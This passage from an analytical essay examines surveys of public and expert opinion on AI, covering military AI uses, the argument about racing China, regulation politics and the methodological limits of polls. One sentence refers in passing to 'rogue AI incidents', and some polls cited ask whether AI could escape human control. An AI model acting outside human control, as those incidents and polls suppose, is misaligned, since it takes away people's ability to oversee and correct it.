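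*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest comparison across countries. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale.

| | AI supports a decision | AI advises during operations | AI acts by itself |
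|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests ways to attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units |

People supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones, and support fell as AI took over more of the decision. The fully autonomous system, which destroys enemies by itself, was the least popular in every country. Otherwise, people didn't distinguish much between the uses. The best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral objections to letting machines kill mattered mostly for the fully autonomous system.

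Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it. The researchers had expected the opposite. Their explanation is that some people may treat dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. For instance, a Finn who finds AI frightening might not want Russia to have it when Finland doesn't.

This is plausible and fits Gallup's result on weapons, but the survey's risk questions weren't about enemies. They covered job losses, manipulated voters, loss of control over people's lives, and existential threats to humanity. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to most statements, which would make perceived risk and support for military AI rise together even if neither affected the other. The statistical model also accounts for people's ratings of AI's benefits, which should remove part of this effect but perhaps not all of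 it.

People who fear AI don't necessarily want to restrain it. Campaigners' warnings that AI is extremely powerful may persuade some people to slow it down and others to give it to the army. Local security matters too. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States were also more supportive. The study leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan and South Korea, where those pressures may be stronger.

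American opposition to the government using AI to choose targets for military strikes seems to have grown since the war with Iran. In October 2026, 57 percent of registered voters told Reuters and Ipsos that they opposed this use, up from 49 percent in August 2025, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the poll. People may have become more worried once they had seen the technology used, rather than only heard about it.

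### "China will win"

President Trump argued for fast AI development in September, playing down public concern and saying that America must beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). Swartz writes that Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, make the same argument against strict regulation.

The argument against slowing down alone is that American rules bind only American companies, so if they slow down and Chinese companies don't, China catches up and may overtake America. The leading country gains economic and military power that it may never give back. On this view, China would still build the same dangerous systems a little later, perhaps with less care, so America would give up its lead without making anyone safer.

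How convincing this is depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, measured at today's pace, and China continues at that pace. If a safety test delays each American release by a month while companies keep training the next model, America's lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. The lead disappears after two and a half years if rules slow American progress by a fifth, and after six months if American companies stop altogether.

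Trump's objection is therefore strong against a long American pause, which China would have no obligation to copy, but much weaker against independent testing. The most lopsided polls are about testing and standards. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent endorsed safety standards, while only 30 percent wanted companies to stop. The president and the public disagree partly because they are thinking of different policies.

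Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could answer that even a month might be decisive. But such a fast process would also leave less time to notice that a system had gone wrong, and if nobody can control the result, it matters little which country built it. The objection is strongest for someone who thinks AI will be both powerful enough to dominate the world and safe enough for its makers to control. Many people in Washington may believe this, though 61 percent of voters polled by Bryson Gillette expected little or no control over superintelligence.

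China's pace also depends partly on America's. Chinese labs learn from American models, so slower American releases would give them less help. The US government can also restrict chip sales to China. In March 2025 Change Research found majority support for stricter rules at home and for slowing China's AI development, so voters seem to like this combination. The Chinese government would dislike it, which would make a treaty harder to negotiate.

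A joint slowdown would answer the objection that a rival might gain, if each side could check on the other, so Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about inspections are a bigger obstacle than public opinion. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher, gave a moral answer when she told the Associated Press that she didn't see why America should do something just because China was doing it. Many voters probably agree, but her answer works only if losing the race is less dangerous than winning it recklessly, which polls can't determine.

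### Has public opinion changed anything?

Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports on an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, conducted before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Most voters wanted new AI regulations and thought their leaders weren't taking the risks seriously enough. According to 商傳媒, 57 percent thought this of the Trump administration and 54 percent thought it of Congress. Eighty percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters supported stricter regulation.

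By the end of October, Congress had passed no federal law regulating AI. Trump had announced that several large developers would voluntarily follow safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreement set no consequences for breaking them. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

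Public pressure may have helped produce the voluntary agreement, but the rogue AI incidents and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter came in the same few months and could have had the same effect. The evidence that opinion has changed federal policy is therefore weak. It is easier to show that policy has lagged behind opinion, since large majorities in repeated polls have wanted more regulation and haven't got it.

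One reason may be that voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that Republicans had a small advantage on the issue in a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena. Two weeks later, AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but this hadn't given the Democrats much of an advantage.

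The parties' supporters are also closer on AI than on other subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, compared with 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. The gap on AI is still large, but a politician from either party could take up regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, have both called for federal action on AI.

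Voters can hold a view firmly without basing their vote on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has spent years warning about AGI, said that AI wasn't most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be. The polls before the election measured attitudes, not votes, so they can't show whether AI decided any race. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same voters over time, or compare candidates who took different positions on AI but were otherwise alike.

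If AI affected the election results, concerns about electricity bills and jobs probably mattered more than fear of superintelligence or China. Data centres were an issue in several major races. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 56 percent supported limits on building data centres. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent of respondents opposed new ones in their own area and 21 percent favoured them. If enough communities refuse data centres, that could slow frontier AI even though nobody voted on whether to let China catch up.

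## How far can these surveys be trusted?

Support for American autonomous weapons rose by 14 points when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had built them first. It is reasonable for people to change their answers when the circumstances change. But answers can also depend on how the question is worded, who responds, and who pays for the survey. Some of these problems distort the results far more than others.

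### Reading about an arms race

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults that included an experiment on wording. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its online panel and kept a sample that matched the population on gender, age, race and education, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*.

Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter of them read nothing else. The others also read one of three short texts:

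- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders wanted much more government investment in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk:** The two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they couldn't understand or control, and a crisis might escalate automatically to cyber and nuclear weapons. Elon Musk called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
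- **Common humanity:** This text repeated the warning about escalation but quoted Stephen Hawking in place of Musk. Hawking feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also thought researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One said that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other said that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

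| Text | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk text had a statistically detectable effect, and only on support for military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same study, reports a 27 percent drop in support, while the study's summary says that support "slightly" decreased. The summary gives the better impression, because the percentage depends on the scoring scale. Zhang and Dafoe scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average fell from about 0.61 to 0.45. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would have shown a drop of less than 5 percent.

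Even this effect might be a fluke. The war-risk and common-humanity texts contained the same warning, but only the one with Musk's quotation reduced support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe also ran six tests, measuring how each of three texts affected responses to two statements. If none of the texts had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level would still be about one in four.

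Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people who warn about an arms race need to explain the trade-offs between policies. Many respondents saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so one answer barely predicted the other. Respondents who read the war-risk text were a little more likely to treat the two as alternatives, with a correlation of −0.12. Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing articles or videos that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

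But wanting both isn't necessarily a mistake, since governments have often built weapons while negotiating limits on them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of an AI arms race makes people more hawkish. The experiment can't test this either, because the comparison group also read that a race was beginning.

### The choices on offer

Changing the available answers can affect survey results more than giving people an article to read. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when voters could choose safety standards instead. That 19-point drop is much larger than any difference in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment. A newspaper that reported only the first figure would miss that many supporters of the ban preferred safety standards.

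Questions about international rules have a similar problem. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked American voters in October 2023 who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half chose an international option over companies and national governments. But that option combined treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations, so someone who trusted only the last of these would have had to choose it too.

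*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer experiment, avoids some of these difficulties by using a conjoint design in seven countries. Respondents judged imaginary policies whose features varied at random, which let researchers estimate how much each feature raised or lowered support. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. The American result is close to the even split that Fox News found in May 2026, and it suggests that the earlier majority for international management was partly due to the answer options offered.

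The same study found that people who considered AI riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the policies but not how risky people considered AI.

### Nine points, two points or no margin at all

The margin of error measures how far a result might be from the truth because of chance in sampling. For a simple random sample, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. When p is 50 percent, the margin is 9.3 points for 111 respondents, the size of IST's survey, and 1.7 points for 3,488, the size of Pew's June 2026 survey.

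Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a slightly larger margin of 1.8 points because weighting makes some people's answers count more than others'. Pew's sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,000. Weighting can reduce precision much more than this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 396 voters but had to weight them so heavily that the sample was only about as precise as a simple random sample of 141, which raises the margin from 5 points to 8.

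This kind of margin doesn't apply to IST's 111 practitioners, because they weren't a random sample. If IST had found another 111 people through referrals, the formula would give a margin of 6.6 points for all 222, but the new respondents might have been colleagues who shared the views of the first ones. The larger survey could then be just as far from what national-security officials in general believe.

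In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts. It had compiled a list of conference speakers and authors and invited all 7,933 for whom it had email addresses, of whom about 13 percent took part. Pew says in its methodology that the results represent only those who responded, but it also gives a margin of error of 3.1 points. A margin of error is useful only for drawing conclusions about people who did not respond, so this one serves no purpose and could mislead readers.

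Random samples of the public have a milder version of the problem. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 86 percent of the panel members it contacted responded, but the response rate was only 3 percent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for too few young people, but not for too many people who enjoy giving their opinions, so the true uncertainty of Pew's figures is larger than 1.8 points.

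An experiment can work with volunteers because it assigns them to groups at random, but it still needs enough of them. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment with 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers report a Chinese AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. If such estimates typically vary by 25 percentage points from person to person, a gap of up to 15 points between the groups could easily be due to chance.

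### How age could reverse CFR's headline

In CFR's survey, 46 percent of respondents expected frontier AI to remain concentrated in 2035. Brandt and Segal report the answers by age. Sixty-one percent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, as did 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64, but only 32 percent of those aged 65 and over. The oldest group was the largest, with 95 people, while the other two had 65 and 64 people.

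Reweighting the headline figure means multiplying each group's result by its assumed share of the profession and adding the products. If half of all foreign-policy experts were aged 35 to 49, 30 percent were 50 to 64 and 20 percent were older, the reweighted figure would be 0.5 × 61 + 0.3 × 53 + 0.2 × 32, or about 53 percent.

| Assumed mix of ages (35–49, 50–64, 65 and over) | Expect concentration |
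|---|---|
| 29%, 29%, 42% (as in the survey) | 46% |
| One third each | 49% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 53% |
| 50%, 50%, none | 57% |

A modest change in who answered could therefore have produced a majority for concentration. Nobody knows the right mix of respondents, because there is no census of foreign-policy experts. One could argue for giving more weight to people still in government, because they will make the decisions, or to retired officials, because they have seen earlier predictions about technology fail. The survey is much more reliable as evidence that experts disagree about concentration than as evidence of which side is larger.

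CFR's result on governance is also safer, because more than 80 percent of respondents expected fragmented rules. Reweighting by age could overturn that only if one age group disagreed sharply with the others. But reweighting can't make up for groups that are nearly absent. Less than 1 percent of those who gave their location were based in South and Southeast Asia, which means at most two people, and giving their answers more weight wouldn't reveal what Indian strategists think.

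### Do people have opinions about AGI?

Someone who has never thought about a subject may still answer a question about it, out of politeness or to finish the survey. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. They look the same as real opinions in a table of results.

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 23 percent of people asked to rate American AI research said they didn't know, as did 27 percent of those asked about Chinese research. Only about 13 percent said this about investing in military AI. People can sensibly have a view on that policy without knowing which country is ahead, but many who didn't answer "don't know" took no side either. In the group that read no extra text, 37 percent either didn't know or neither agreed nor disagreed with more investment in military AI.

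Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of Americans who didn't use chatbots weren't sure whether the United States or China was ahead in AI, compared with 28 percent of those who did use them. Public First got nearly the opposite result on the same subject in the same month, so many of the people who chose a country probably had no firm view.

Numerical answers can hide uncertainty too, because people who don't know often choose a number near the middle. Zhang and Dafoe asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave it a 54 percent chance of existing by 2028. This forecast now looks far better than the 2061 date implied by AI researchers' answers in 2016, but it may have been partly luck. The same people also considered 13 problems that AI might cause, from biased hiring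 to failures of critical systems, and on average gave each one between a 55 and a 69 percent chance of affecting many Americans within ten years.

The answer about critical systems is especially doubtful, because the description said that a failure could kill at least 10 percent of humanity. Respondents rated managing this danger as slightly less important than making sure that AI followed human values, although the description of that problem mentioned only harm to individual users. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that respondents took into account how unlikely the disaster was, but they had given it a 55 percent chance, only 5 points less than the milder problem. The importance scale also stopped at "very important", which left little room to rank a catastrophe above an ordinary harm. Many people probably responded to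 the general topic rather than the details.

Some respondents weren't paying attention. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* describes respondents who, when asked which technologies used "robotics", failed to select items with the word "robots" in them. This was more common among people who took an unusual amount of time over the survey.

People seem to have real feelings about AI, which they apply to AGI when a pollster brings it up. Zhang and Dafoe found that 8 percent thought high-level machine intelligence was almost certain within 10 years and 41 percent within 50, so the answers changed sensibly with the length of the period. Support for building it also correlated fairly strongly (0.61) with support for developing AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues found something similar for military AI. Polls about superintelligence are therefore reasonable evidence of whether people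 trust the technology and the companies behind it, but poor evidence of what they would think about a particular treaty after a month of public debate.

### Who paid for the poll?

Advocacy groups pay for many AI polls. The AI Policy Institute, for example, advocates "a more cautious path". In its 2024 poll, reported by TIME, 50 percent of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and tough testing requirements. Only 23 percent wanted to build such systems as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The cautious option assumed that America could restrain every other country, which made that option more attractive because voters didn't have to choose between safety and falling behind.

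A poll from the other side has a similar weakness. America's New Majority Project asked Americans whether the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to their safety than rapid AI development at home, and more agreed than disagreed. Naming the party instead of the country probably made the threat sound worse. The project advises that this threat "can soften support for restrictions", but it admits that rapid development is still a minority position. That admission is more credible than the finding about China because it hurts the project's own case.

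A survey sponsor's stake in the results isn't always obvious. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which more people supported guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important to lead China in technology. The poll's sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition of creative organisations whose members could gain from stronger copyright. The result may be accurate, but it doesn't show that people would give up a technological lead over China to protect musicians.

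A sponsor can influence results far more through wording than by hiding unfavourable polls. If the public were evenly split on an issue and a sponsor paid for five random polls of 1,000 people but published only the most favourable, it would gain about 2 points on average. Adding an answer option to the question about data centres changed the result by 19 points. Readers should therefore check the full question and its answer options first, then the questions asked just before it, which can put people in a particular mood.

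A sponsored poll can also be compared with polls from organisations that have no stake in the issue. In a 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. That fits well with Quinnipiac's and Gallup's results on safety rules, so the poll's sponsorship is a weak reason to dismiss the finding. Academic surveys have funders too. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for Zhang and Dafoe's work, but the researchers registered their analysis in advance and published their data, so others could check whether they had selected convenient results.

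### Why experts and the public disagree

Comparing experts with the public works best when both groups answer the same questions. Pew did this in the second half of 2024, surveying 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
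| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

Experts and the public had very different hopes for AI but nearly the same views on regulation. A politician who wants looser rules therefore can't easily claim expert support.

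The high share of men among the experts explains a small part of their gap with the public. Among the experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56 percent implies that about three-quarters of them were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent, and the gap would have shrunk from 39 points to 33.

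In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate scenarios from a list of 71. On a scale from −100 to 100, experts rated AI's risk at 19 and its benefit at 15 on average, while the public rated them at 35 and −5. Perceived benefits counted about three times as much as perceived risks in the experts' overall judgement of AI, and about twice as much in the public's.

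Both groups largely agreed on which developments were more likely, but the public was more inclined to expect that AI would escape human control or destroy humanity. The experts were a convenience sample, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Brauner and colleagues measured risk by asking respondents about danger to themselves, so a professor with a secure job may have had good reason to report little risk.

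Experts tend to attribute their greater enthusiasm for AI to their knowledge of it, and there is some evidence for this. In 2018, 58 percent of Americans with programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31 percent of those without it. Programmers were still more supportive after Zhang and Dafoe accounted for income, education and gender. But people who already like technology are more likely to learn programming, so their knowledge may not have caused their enthusiasm.

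People's interests probably affect their answers as well. McClain and colleagues found that 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Both groups know the technology well, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Working for a company may make people trust the industry more, or those who distrust it may stay at universities.

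The comparison most relevant to world politics has the weakest sample of experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts and voters about 18 risks, including an AI arms race that leads to fighting between the United States and China, and a shift in world power toward authoritarian governments. Voters generally considered the risks more likely and more harmful than experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. But only 120 of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed, or 1.5 percent, agreed to take part, despite the offer of a $50 gift card.

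One question also changed its subject halfway through, asking first how likely a shift of power towards authoritarianism was, then how much "losing an AI race" would affect society. Someone might fear the first and care little about the second. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their data can't show whether experts are complacent, perhaps because they help to create the risks, or whether voters are too alarmed. Neither group has special expertise on war or the balance of power.

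### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would describe a particular system instead of asking about "AGI". It could ask people to suppose that in 2030 an American company has AI that does any desk job better and more cheaply than a skilled person, and that China's best AI is some way behind. It could then ask whether the government should delay the system's release by a year for safety tests.

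Each respondent would read one of four versions, chosen at random. China would be either six months or three years behind, and it would have either accepted or refused inspections. With about 770 people reading each version, a difference of more than 5 percentage points between any two would be unlikely to be due to chance. The total would be about 3,100 people, fewer than in Pew's June survey.

The answer options should include "I haven't thought about this" as well as "not sure". Researchers could then ask the same people the same question three months later. If a third of them had changed sides without any major news, the first result would have mostly reflected answers from people with no real opinion. Researchers should also ask separately when AGI is likely to exist.

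Specialists should answer the same questions, and surveys of them mainly need a better list of people to invite. The TRIP project's attempt to reach every international relations scholar at American universities is a good model. Similar lists of Chinese, Indian and European scholars would be harder to compile, and scholars in China might not feel free to answer. Asking Chinese respondents what they think most of their colleagues believe would partly help, because answering that is less risky than stating their own view.
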